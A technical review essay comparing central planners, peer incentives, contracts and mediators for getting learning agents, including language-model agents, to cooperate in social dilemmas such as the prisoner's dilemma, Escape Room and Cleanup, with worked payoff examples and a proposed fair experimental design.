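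Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma can promise to pay the other for cooperating, and both promise 2.1. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 but pays 2.1, which leaves 2.9, so it does better by cooperating. Cooperating is also better against a defector, because the player gets 2.1 instead of 1.

Suppose A tries the trick from the previous game and names only 1.1. B's promise still makes cooperation the better choice for A, but 1.1 is no longer enough to make B cooperate when A does. B defects, and A ends with 2.1 instead of 3. The trick fails because A can't cancel B's promise. Under Varian's rules a player's payment depends only on what the other player does, whereas Jackson and Wilkie let players promise to return payments they receive.

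LIO has the same restriction, because an agent's incentive function depends on the actions of others and not on its own. When all agents can give rewards, LIO's promises are therefore closer to Varian's than to Jackson and Wilkie's. Yang and colleagues did not design LIO with this in mind, and nobody has shown that LIO agents reach cooperation when greed exceeds fear and the rewards they give are subtracted in full from their own.

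The general version of the mechanism deals with harms of any size. Suppose a factory chooses to produce $x$ units, which does harm $e(x)$ to a neighbour. The neighbour names a price $p_2$, which the factory must pay per unit. The factory names a price $p_1$, which the neighbour receives per unit. The factory also pays a penalty that grows with the gap between the two prices, so it names the price it expects the neighbour to name.

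The neighbour's payoff is $p_1 x - e(x)$. Its own price is not in this formula, but it affects the factory's output $x$. If $p_1$ is higher than the harm from one more unit, the neighbour wants more production and lowers its price. If $p_1$ is lower, it raises its price. It is satisfied only when $p_1$ equals the harm from the last unit. Because the two prices are equal, the factory then pays a Pigovian tax without a planner having to calculate it.

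Varian's mechanism therefore makes the argument from local knowledge precise. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities and Public Goods*, an earlier version of Varian's paper, assumes that the agents have full information and the regulator does not. The agents need to know how much they benefit or harm one another. But Varian reports that the mechanism also works with naive agents that adjust their prices step by step, which makes it more promising for learning agents than a scheme that requires perfect foresight.

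Another possible remedy is to let players make offers in turn. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a response to Jackson and Wilkie, finds that alternating offers preserve efficient outcomes in more cases than simultaneous offers do. The result concerns two-player games in which the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium. Alternating offers could therefore help in Stag Hunt, where promises might otherwise disrupt cooperation, but the result doesn't show that players can escape a prisoner's dilemma.

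All of these arrangements need someone to enforce the promises, and Varian's also needs someone to forbid certain kinds of promises. The enforcer has a smaller job than a planner, because it needs no objective for the group and no knowledge of the harm. But the arrangements still depend on a trusted central party.

### Repetition and reciprocity

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need promises or an enforcer. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. If a player values the next round at $\delta$ times the present one, cooperating for ever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Defecting brings the lone defector's payoff $T$ once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

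$\delta \ge \dfrac{T - 3}{T - 1}$

The threshold is one third when $T$ is 4 and one half when $T$ is 5. Learning agents usually value a reward at the next step at more than 0.9 times the same reward now, so they easily meet both thresholds.

Repetition also lets player B hold out against A's promise of 1.1. If B accepts, B gets 1.1 a round and A gets 3.9. If B refuses and defects, each gets 1. By refusing, B loses only 0.1 a round while A loses 2.9, so B can keep refusing until A agrees to cooperate. Repetition could also let the agents at the door in Escape Room take turns paying the lever-pullers, and stop covering for one that missed its turn. Törbel's villagers had a similar advantage, since they could expect to share the same pasture for the rest of their lives.

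The calculation shows that cooperation can last once both players expect it, but not how they come to expect it. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and independent learners often end up there. DRIVE is inspired by reciprocity but builds the exchange into its protocol, so its agents do not have to discover it.

Reciprocity also weakens as groups become larger and more open. An agent that can leave after defecting, or return under a new identity, loses little from punishment in later rounds. If there is a 60 per cent chance that two players will never meet again, $\delta$ is at most 0.4, and cooperation fails when the lone defector's payoff is 5. Free entry and exit make peer incentives easier to adopt than a planner, but they also remove the threat of later punishment that sustains cooperation without an enforcer.

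## The case for contracts and mediators that agents choose to accept

Contracts and mediators keep a central enforcer, as Varian's compensation mechanism does, and let the agents decide what it enforces or whether to submit to it. Because participation is voluntary, an arrangement works only if each agent expects to do at least as well inside it as outside, a condition that a planner's taxes don't have to meet.

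### A proposal and a vote

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) add two steps to the start of a game. First, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the state of the game and what everyone does. The transfers always sum to zero and can include one for signing. Then the agents vote. If anyone rejects the contract, they play the original game. If everyone accepts, the contract applies until the game ends. Agents can still take any action, but the contract changes the reward they get for it.

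In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, player A might propose the familiar transfer of 1.1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator. Both players expect 3 under the contract and 1 without it, so both accept. But because B gets only 1 by refusing, A can also demand a transfer of almost 2 from B as a condition of the contract, leaving A with almost 5 and B with just over 1.

A contract can still work when greed exceeds fear. When a lone defector's payoff rises to 5, a transfer of 2.1 still makes cooperation the better choice. In the previous section, A exploited this game by defecting and paying B to cooperate, which left A with 3.9. A could propose the same deal as a contract, but it would get almost 5 from a contract that combines mutual cooperation with a payment for signing. Because A keeps whatever the group gains, it does best when that gain is as large as possible.

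The veto also deals with second-order free-riding. In the Escape Room with sixteen agents and eleven lever-pullers, no single agent would reward all the lever-pullers. But the five agents that leave through the door could sign a contract in which each gives 2.25 of its reward to the lever-pullers. Each lever-puller would then receive slightly more than the 1 it loses, and each of the five would keep 7.75. None of the five can leave the contributions to the others, because a veto cancels the contract and the door stays shut.

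### When every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for subgame-perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone from any point in the game onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. Let $W^*$ be the highest total return the agents can achieve and $V_j^0$ the return of agent $j$ when there is no contract. The others reject anything that gives them less than $V_j^0$, so the proposer $i$ can get at most

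$W^* - \sum_{j \neq i} V_j^0$

In the prisoner's dilemma, this limit is 6 − 1 = 5. The proposer reaches it with a contract that fines an agent for any departure from the best joint plan by as much as an agent could earn in the whole game. The contract also sets signing payments that bring every other agent's return down to $V_j^0$. A contract that leads to a lower total return would leave the proposer with less, so the proposer has no reason to offer one.

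The theorem requires that every agent observes the full state, that contracts can specify transfers as large as those fines, and that only one agent can propose contracts. The enforcer must also be able to tell who deviated. In general this requires seeing every agent's action, but the state alone is enough if each deviation changes it in a distinct way.

The proof also overlooks a coordination problem, because it assumes that an agent offered slightly more than $V_j^0$ will accept. When agents vote at the same time, an agent that expects someone else to reject gains nothing by accepting, so rejecting every contract is also an equilibrium. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker theorem for a similar scheme, that contracts can support cooperation in equilibrium. They acknowledge that everyone rejecting and defecting can also be an equilibrium. Having agents vote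 one after another should remove the problem, because the last voter would know that its vote decides.

The result also fails when the right to propose can pass from one agent to another, because an agent may give up some of the group's return to keep that right. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which one player may propose contracts only while one of the two cooperates and the other defects. That player therefore proposes contracts that maintain this outcome, which gives the two a total of −3 a round, when mutual cooperation would give −2.

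### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. For each game, they fixed the form of the contract and let the agents choose one number in it. In Cleanup, the number is a payment of up to 0.2 to an agent for each piece of waste it cleans, funded equally by the other agents. In Harvest, it is a charge of up to 10 for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby.

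In the traffic game Emergency Merge, an ambulance approaches a junction behind several slower cars. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. The cars lose reward by letting the ambulance through, so they would never agree to it without payment, but a contract lets the ambulance subsidize them for staying behind it.

Agents that trained on these games directly, with proposing and voting as extra actions, learned to cooperate in the simple ones but fell behind in Cleanup and Harvest. A new contract looks bad to agents that have not yet learned how to act under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained agents using a two-phase method called MOCA. The agents play under random contracts for the first nine tenths of training, then learn which contracts to propose and accept while their play stays frozen. The AI Economist's agents similarly practised under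 many tax rates before its planner began to optimise.

With contracts, agents reached the best possible welfare in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge, MOCA did at least as well as a single policy trained to control every agent, except in two-agent Harvest, where there are enough apples that the agents hardly compete. Agents that could give each other reward at any time, without committing beforehand, did much worse. But the single policy is a weak benchmark in large groups, because the number of joint actions it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents.

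These results are weaker evidence about hold-outs than the group sizes suggest. If seven agents each independently accept a proposal half the time, all seven accept less than 1 per cent of the time, so a proposer that needs them all rarely finds out whether its contract works. In MOCA's second phase, a proposal needed the consent of only two agents, chosen at random from the non-proposers. This made learning easier, but it removed much of the difficulty of getting eight agents to agree.

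### Handing over the move

A mediator changes who chooses the agents' actions but doesn't change their rewards. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) give each agent the extra action of joining the mediator. The mediator then chooses actions for all the agents that joined, and its choices can depend on which agents those are. Agents that stay out choose for themselves.

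In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both join, and can defect for a player that joins alone. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Join | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Joining the mediator is never worse for a player than cooperating or defecting independently, and it is better than defecting when the other player joins. The arrangement requires no transfer of reward, and it works just as well when a lone defector's payoff is 5, because the mediator never cooperates with a player that has not joined.

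With three players, one can gain more by not joining the mediator. In the public goods game that Ivanov and colleagues use, each of three players has 1 unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. If two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that only maximises the welfare of its members will contribute for any two that join, so the third stays out.

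They prevent this by training the mediator under two constraints. Agents that join must expect at least as much reward as they would get by staying out, and agents that stay out must expect no more than they would get by joining. During training, the mediator's objective gives more weight to an agent's reward when the first constraint is violated, and counts that reward negatively when the second is violated.

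In the three-player game, the mediator can satisfy both constraints by contributing 75 per cent of the time when only two players join. The outsider's expected reward is then 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as if it joined. The trained mediator learned to contribute 77 per cent of the time. The table gives average rewards on a scale where 1 means that everyone always contributes.

| Players | No mediator | Welfare only | With both constraints |
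|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

A mediator can therefore cope with agents that refuse to join better than a contract that any single agent can veto, because it still acts for those that joined. But deterring refusal lowers the members' own expected payoff, from 0.33 to 0.25 each when two of three agents join.

Voluntary participation can also lower the best achievable welfare. In one game, mutual cooperation gives two players 2 each, mutual defection gives them 1 each, and a sacrifice by the second player gives the first 5 and the second nothing. The sacrifice has the highest total, but the second player would not join a mediator that always chose it, because mutual defection gives that player more. The best the mediator can do is choose mutual cooperation half the time and the sacrifice half the time, which gives the second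 player exactly 1 and the pair 4.5. The trained mediator reached about 4.35. A contract could reach 5, because the first player could pay the second slightly more than 1 for the sacrifice.

The length of the commitment also matters. Ivanov and colleagues tested a two-step game in which the first player loses 1 in the first step by cooperating and gains 2 in the second. The player joined the mediator in the first step about 1 per cent of the time when it could decide at each step, and 99 per cent of the time when it had to decide once for both steps. Longer commitments let an agent accept a loss now for a gain later, but make it harder to withdraw if the mediator performs badly.

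These games are all simple, and the best joint behaviour was known in advance. The constraints also protect only against single agents staying out, not against groups staying out together.

### Paying for outcomes

Contracts can also come from a party that wants work done, which economists call a principal. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) study a principal that makes a new offer at every step of a game, listing a payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the offer and acts, and the principal sees the outcome but not the action. Payments cannot be negative, so an agent that ignores the offer is no worse off than without it.

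In one of their examples, the agent can make an effort that costs it 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 90 per cent. A payment of $b$ for the good outcome makes effort worthwhile in a single step if $0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b$, so the principal must offer at least 1. With an offer of 1, the principal expects to pay 0.9. If it could see the agent's action, it could pay for the effort directly, and 0.8 would be enough.

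Hidden actions can also lead a self-interested principal not to pay for useful work. In this example, the good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal, and paying for effort is profitable. If the outcome were worth 1.1, effort would still raise the joint gain from 0.11 to 0.19. But the principal would earn 0.09 by paying for effort and 0.11 by offering nothing, so it would offer nothing.

Ivanov and colleagues find the best offers over many steps by alternately calculating the agent's best response to the current offers and the principal's best offers given that response. In a game of $T$ steps, this method reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium after at most $T+1$ rounds. The first round settles the last step, where nobody has to think about the future, and each further round settles at least one earlier step. In small random games, a learned version came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best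 return for the principal, even though it recommended the best action in only about 90 per cent of states.

They also tested the method on a version of the Coin Game in which each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other's colour. The principal recommended actions and paid agents so that following the recommendation was the best choice whatever the other agent did. Welfare matched that of fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just over 30 per cent of the agents' total rewards. New agents that learned independently under the finished scheme behaved almost the same way. With the same budget, paying each agent a fixed share of the group's total produced much lower welfare.

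This principal is close to a planner that can only reward. It stands outside the game, aims to raise the agents' total return, and pays from its own funds. In the version with several agents, it also sees their actions, so the experiment does not test the setting with hidden actions that motivates the theory. It adds a limit on power to the planner's case, since the principal can pay an agent but never fine it.

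### Contracts that language models write

The agents in these experiments chose from contract forms that researchers had designed. Language models can write their own contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four one-shot social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each model had to maximise its own points. It proposed a contract or a mediator, the players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winner. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The second column shows payoffs after the mix of models has shifted over 1,000 steps towards those that earned the most.

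| | All six models equally common | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models usually wrote workable contracts. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Contracts did better than mediators at first because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to let a mediator move for them when doing so would have been better for them. This advantage disappeared once the better models took over. But in Stag Hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get the two weakest models to cooperate, perhaps because the extra stages confused them.

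Models gained unequally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. The theory gives the proposer an advantage, which may explain part of this gap, though weaker models also played worse in general.

These were single decisions, and the models could read the payoffs in the prompt. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board by giving up a coloured chip for each square, and each starts with chips of mostly one colour. They can promise to cover each other's moves, but either may break the promise later. Before moving, they have eight turns to negotiate a contract. One type of contract turns the agreement into code that transfers chips automatically. Another leaves the negotiation as plain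 text, and a separate language model decides at each move whether the agreement covers it. A third moves points between players at the end.

Wyse and colleagues report that these contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the result does not show how a strong negotiator would treat a weak one. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) is a newer work on the subject.

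### What the enforcer must see and do

Voluntary schemes don't need a planner that knows what is best, but they still need somebody with power over the agents. Agents cannot break the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues because the simulation changes the agents' rewards directly. In CT-Bench, a player that owes a chip it no longer has immediately scores zero, a penalty that few real enforcers could impose. Mediators need control over the agents' actions, since an agent that could join and then defect would do so. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that cryptography might one day replace the trusted party, but their mediator runs centrally.

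Enforcers also need to observe what they enforce. To enforce a rule against taking apples with fewer than four neighbours, somebody must count the neighbours. Somebody must also know beforehand that taking such apples does the damage. In these experiments the researchers supplied that knowledge, much as a planner's designer would. The mediator acts only on what its members see, but its training used every agent's observations and rewards. Contracts in plain text reduce the need to specify everything in advance, but whoever interprets them has discretion. If the interpreter favours one side or misreads the agreement, the parties have the same problem as agents under a bad planner.

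Private information causes a different problem for both contracts and peer incentives. The proposer in the theorem knows how little each agent will accept. Suppose that, without a contract, A always gets 1, while B gets 1 nine times out of ten and 2 otherwise, and A cannot tell which. Under a contract, both would cooperate and get 3 before any payment for signing. If A asks B for just under 2, B accepts nine times out of ten, and A expects about 4.6. If A asks for just under 1, B always accepts, but A gets only about 4. A asks for the larger amount, so one deal in ten fails although both players could have gained from it.

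## Which arrangement reaches higher welfare

Few experiments test a planner and peer incentives in the same environment. Yang and colleagues devised both the peer scheme LIO and the planner MetaGrad but did not compare them, and their Escape Room test of MetaGrad used agents that could not reward one another. The main direct comparison comes from Hua and colleagues, who tested their tax planner, LOPT, against LIO and its decentralised version, LIO-dec.

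### A tax planner against LIO

Agents under both approaches played the two-agent and three-agent versions of Escape Room, where the best group returns are 9 and 8, although Hua and colleagues print these values in reverse order. LOPT reached both optima and stayed there, and its agents opened the door in a single step. LIO and LIO-dec came close to both, but their returns fluctuated because agents sometimes abandoned their roles, which Hua and colleagues call betrayal.

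Some of this instability may come from the exploration settings. The agents explore by sometimes acting at random, and the chance of a random action falls to a minimum during training. That minimum was 5 per cent for LOPT in both rooms, while for both versions of LIO it was 10 per cent in the smaller room and 30 per cent in the larger one. If an exploring agent picks evenly among its three actions, a 30 per cent minimum makes it choose wrongly one time in five. Three fully trained agents would then all choose correctly in only 51 per cent of steps, compared with 90 per cent under LOPT's minimum. If Hua and colleagues left exploration on when they measured returns, they may have counted some random actions as betrayals.

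In two-agent Cleanup where the agents could turn, LOPT came near the best welfare on both the 7 by 7 and the 10 by 10 map, while LIO failed to learn an efficient policy. When Hua and colleagues stopped the agents from turning on the larger map, LOPT was stable but LIO was not.

The planner clearly beat LIO in these runs, but the other results make it harder to conclude that planners beat peers. On the 7 by 7 map, ordinary learners with no incentives also came near the best welfare, so the dilemma there was mild once agents could turn. LIO did worse than these learners. A simpler peer scheme, in which agents can give rewards as one of their actions, did well on the small map and poorly on the larger one. LIO's failure on the small map is therefore better explained by LIO or its settings than by a general weakness of peer incentives.

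The learning algorithms may have differed too. The settings listed for LOPT have the same form as those of the baselines that use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. LIO's settings match those of the simpler actor-critic baselines. If LOPT's agents used PPO and LIO's used actor-critic, the two methods differ in both the incentive scheme and the learning algorithm.

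Hua and colleagues compared LOPT with LIO only with up to three agents, because for the five-player Cleanup they kept just the baselines that had scaled better in the two-player game.

LOPT also has more information. Its planner sees the whole map, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of its bank, while a LIO agent sees its own surroundings and the others' actions. Altmann and colleagues point out that LIO also learns under full observability, so the gap is smaller than the labels "central" and "decentralised" suggest. But in Cleanup, an agent that cannot see the river has to judge the cleaner's work from the cleaner's actions alone.

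### Tit for tat against a regulator

*Data sharing games* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2021) tests reciprocity and a tax-setting regulator in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. A citizen sells data to a company. The citizen can cheat by supplying false data, and the company can cheat by not paying for the data or not protecting it. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The paper measures welfare as the average of the two payoffs, so the highest possible score is 5, and the score is 3 when one player exploits the other.

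In the setting without a regulator, Gallego and colleagues fixed the company's strategy and let the citizen learn. When the company played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the citizen's previous move, welfare reached 5. Defecting once gains the citizen 1, but if she then goes back to cooperating, she gets 0 instead of 5 in the next round. They note that a citizen who could not remember the previous round would not have learned to cooperate.

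Reciprocity was also fragile. Welfare fell sharply when the citizen acted at random 70 per cent of the time, because the company kept retaliating against accidental defections. The best remedy was for the company to cooperate unconditionally 70 per cent of the time, which recovered about half a point of welfare. If it forgave much more often than that, the citizen learned to exploit it.

The regulator taxes each player's payoff, returns the revenue in equal shares and uses reinforcement learning to maximise welfare. One version chooses among rates of 0, 15, 30 and 50 per cent, and the other can set any rate up to 50 per cent. In some runs, the regulator also paid both players a bonus whenever both cooperated during the first 500 of 1,000 iterations.

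| Arrangement | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|
| Company always defects | 1 |
| Company plays tit for tat | 5 |
| Regulator with four tax rates | slides to 1 |
| Regulator with any rate up to 50 per cent | about 3 |
| The same regulator with a bonus for cooperation | near 5 |
| Bonus without taxes | declines |

Taxes alone could have solved this game, so the regulator's score of 3 reflects how it learned. At a tax rate $\tau$, a lone defector ends with $6 - 3\tau$ and a lone cooperator with $3\tau$. Defecting is therefore better by $1 - 3\tau$, whatever the other player does, and any rate above one third makes cooperating better. Both regulators could set such a rate but probably started below it. The regulator with four rates averages about 24 per cent if it chooses evenly among them, and the other begins near 25 per cent if its parameter starts at zero. At 25 per cent a player still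 gains 0.25 by defecting, so the players still learn to defect, but more slowly than they would without a tax.

The bonus may have kept the players cooperating until the tax rate passed one third, which would explain why they kept cooperating after the bonus ended. Or their policies may have become so fixed that 500 iterations were too few to change them. Even a large bonus failed without taxes.

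Tit for tat scored 5 and the regulator scored 3, but the comparison was uneven. Gallego and colleagues programmed the company's strategy by hand, while the regulator had to learn its taxes from scratch. The players under the regulator had no memory, so they could not have reciprocated. The tax results come from five runs of each version. The study shows that a well-chosen reciprocal strategy beats a poorly trained planner, but it does not test whether two learning players would find tit for tat on their own.

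### Peers and institutions in evolutionary models

Evolutionary models replace learning with imitation, so strategies that earn more spread through a population. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares peer punishment, in which individuals fine defectors at their own expense, with pool punishment, in which they pay into a sanctioning fund before anyone has defected. Peer punishment is more efficient, since nobody pays when nobody defects. Pool punishment is more stable, provided the fund also punishes cooperators who do not pay into it. According to *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), this is because people who do not pay into a fund are visible even when there are no defectors, while a cooperator who would never punish looks the same as a punisher until somebody defects.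 In the experiment in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, volunteers could choose either kind. They moved towards the pool when it could fine cooperators who did not pay into it, and otherwise stayed with peer punishment, which sustained cooperation less reliably. A pool is only partly a planner, because it has no objective of its own and depends on voluntary contributions. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) notes that such pools rarely emerge in very large populations without an additional fund for rewards.

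*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model in which peers and an outside institution act at the same time. Each member of the population plays the prisoner's dilemma as a cooperator, a defector, a punisher (who cooperates and gives up some payoff to penalise defectors) or a rewarder (who cooperates and gives up some payoff to reward cooperators). The institution can reward or fine any of the four types. It is not subject to selection, so unlike a punisher it cannot die out.

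Two formulas from the model explain how the institution and the peers interact. The model assumes, as in the game with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, that defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does. If a share $z$ of the population are punishers who each take $\delta_P$ from a defector, and a share $w$ are rewarders who each give $\delta_R$ to a cooperator, a defector earns more than a plain cooperator by

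$1 - \delta_P z - \delta_R w$

With penalties of 3 and no rewarders, defectors earn less than plain cooperators once more than a third of the population are punishers. But punishers also earn less than plain cooperators, by $\epsilon_P y$, where $\epsilon_P$ is the cost of punishing and $y$ is the share of defectors. If $\epsilon_P$ is 0.5 and a tenth of the population defects, the gap is 0.05 per game, which is small but enough for plain cooperators to gain share from punishers.

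An institution that pays punishers slightly more than 0.05 closes the gap, and every additional punisher then raises the expected penalty for all defectors. If the institution pays plain cooperators instead, it has to cover the defector's whole advantage, which is 1 when nobody punishes. This fits the results of Nguyen and colleagues, in which rewarding punishers and rewarders substantially improved both cooperation and welfare, while subsidising plain cooperators had little effect. Fines were consistently effective only when imposed on defectors, and fining punishers or rewarders reduced cooperation and welfare.

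In this model, an institution does the most good by supporting peers, which suggests that combining a planner with peer incentives may work better than either alone. However, the individuals in the model copy successful strategies rather than plan, and nobody seems to have tried the combination with reinforcement learners in a game such as Cleanup.

### Language-model agents

The closest comparison using language models is by Tewolde and colleagues, who test repeated play against contracts and mediators. Their study compares reciprocity with voluntary enforcement, however, and includes no planner.

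Other experiments test peer sanctions alone, with discouraging results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses language models to repeat a public goods game first played by people, in which players could pay to penalise one another after seeing what each had contributed. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens at every model size tested. The punishments that models gave in one round were almost unrelated to those they had received in the previous round.

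In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models choose each round between a group without sanctions and a group whose members can spend tokens to reward or penalise one another. The main finding is that reasoning models tend to free-ride. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a public goods game with punishment, which could in principle allow a comparison between a central authority and peers.

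These results don't establish that a planner would do better. Most of the planners and peer schemes in the earlier sections work by changing what agents learn, but a language model whose parameters stay fixed during the game doesn't learn that way. It has to read about an incentive and decide to respond. A model that ignores a fine from another player may also ignore one from a planner.

### How studies count welfare

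Two studies of the same game may report scores that are not comparable because they count incentives differently. In the five-agent Escape Room with two lever-pullers, perfect play scores 28 when only extrinsic rewards are counted, but about 26 for MetaGrad, because Yang and colleagues subtract the planner's incentives. The table compares three ways of scoring the same behaviour, both when a planner supplies incentives from outside the group and when the agents at the door give them to the lever-pullers.

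| What the score counts | Planner pays | Agents at the door pay |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic rewards | 28 | 28 |
| Extrinsic rewards minus incentives paid | 26 | 26 |
| What the five agents end up with | 30 | 28 |

Comparing MetaGrad's 26 with a peer scheme's 28 would suggest that the peers had done better, although the agents had behaved identically. In the two-agent room, perfect play scores 9 when measured by extrinsic rewards and about 8 by MetaGrad's method. Hua and colleagues' results for LIO approach the optimum of 9. The bottom row has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the money the planner spends.

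If the incentive is a transfer, the recipient gains what the payer loses, so the total stays at 28. Subtracting incentives from the total makes sense only if the resources disappear, or if whoever runs the planner cares about its budget and not about the agents who receive the money.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, a 2026 paper, counts each incentive's effect on both the institution and the agent it rewards or punishes. When an institution spends 1 on a reward and the cooperator receives $a$, total welfare changes by $-(1-a)$. When it spends 1 on punishment and the defector loses $\hat a$, total welfare changes by $-(1+\hat a)$. If no value is lost in delivery, so that $a$ and $\hat a$ are both 1, the reward leaves total welfare unchanged and the fine lowers it by 2. A tax that returns its revenue, such as LOPT's or Gallego and colleagues', avoids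 most of this loss, and a fine that nobody has to pay avoids all of it.

A study that reports only how often agents cooperate may favour the scheme with lower welfare. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, find that peer punishment usually produces more cooperation than peer reward but lower welfare after costs. Making punishment more powerful for the same cost usually lowered welfare further. They found a similar conflict for institutions. When an institution's rewards delivered only 0.7 units for each unit it spent, welfare peaked at an incentive that got only about half the population to cooperate.

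### When theory favours each side

A planner can add up everyone's losses but lacks the affected peers' information about how large those losses are. To see the tradeoff, suppose an action raises one agent's welfare by 1. Half the time it lowers the others' total welfare by 3 and should not happen, and half the time it lowers their total welfare by 0.5 and should. Only the affected agents can tell which case applies. The table gives the change in total welfare per opportunity to act.

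| | Action costs others 3 | Action costs others 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | −2 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| Planner that cannot tell the cases apart, with a fine of 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner that sees the harm | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| One victim, who can pay the agent to refrain | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Ten victims, who each decide alone whether to pay | −2 | +0.5 | −0.75 |

A single victim loses 3 in the bad case, so it pays slightly more than 1 to prevent the action, and it pays nothing in the mild case. The payment is a transfer, so it does not change total welfare. This arrangement reaches higher welfare than a planner that has to fine both cases or neither. With ten victims, each loses only 0.3 in the bad case, and none will pay 1 alone. The poorly informed planner then reaches higher welfare than peer payments, and a planner that sees the harm does better still.

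Peers also have to set many more incentives as the group grows. If every agent can reward every other, five agents have 20 incentives to learn and a hundred agents have 9,900, while a planner sets one for each agent. Schemes in which agents set incentives only for their neighbours avoid this growth. They suit local harms but can do little about waste that a shared river carries to distant agents.

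Repeated contact strengthens the case for peer incentives. Ten victims who expect to meet again can take turns paying, and two players who remember each other's moves may need no payments, as the experiment with the tit-for-tat company showed. But that experiment also showed that retaliation lowers both players' payoffs when one of them often acts at random.

Central authority also has running costs. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025), a theoretical study of monitoring in networks, finds that central monitoring lowers welfare or leaves it unchanged if it differs from decentralised monitoring only in costing more. It raises welfare only if it makes members' activities reinforce one another strongly enough, and the required strength depends on network size.

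The experiments with learning agents test almost none of this. LOPT's planner sees everything, so peers never have the advantage of knowing more than it does. The comparisons with LIO involve two or three agents, so the harms are never spread widely enough to give the planner its advantage. The comparisons therefore mostly test which method is easier to train. LOPT was easier in Hua and colleagues' experiments, but that does not show which arrangement would do better in a large group or with a planner that sees less.

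### What a fair test would need

The researchers who run these comparisons usually designed one of the methods, and theirs usually wins. MetaGrad, IQ-Flow, DRIVE and LOPT each beat most of their rivals in their own designers' experiments. Designers know how to tune their own method, and an older method may fail when other researchers run it. A team with no stake in either side should therefore run the test, using the same learning algorithm and exploration settings for every agent and putting the same effort into tuning each scheme.

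The planner and the peers should have equal information. The team could run each scheme twice, first with the planner and every peer seeing the whole state, and then with each seeing only what one agent can see. The team needs both runs to tell whether LOPT's lead comes from the planner's view of the state or from its authority. If the lead disappears in the second run, it came from the view.

The planner and the peers should also have equal budgets. In the five-agent Escape Room, a limit of 3 per episode would be enough for either side, since the lever-pullers need slightly more than 2. The planner would fund its budget by taxing the agents, and each peer would lose the full amount it gave away, unlike LIO's givers in most of Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Peers should also be able to save and borrow, as LOPT's planner can through its bank.

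After training, the team should replace some agents with newcomers that never trained under the scheme, which could include fresh learners, agents trained elsewhere, and an agent that accepts rewards but never gives any. This test is harder on peer incentives than on a planner, because each newcomer in a peer scheme also replaces an agent that gave rewards. The test should keep this real difference between the arrangements, but the team should also report results with the original agents that gave rewards still in place.

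The team should measure welfare as the sum of extrinsic returns and report separately how much reward was transferred, how much was destroyed, and what the worst-off agent ended up with. The last figure matters because one agent can lose out even when the joint return is high, as happened with LIO in the asymmetric Escape Room.

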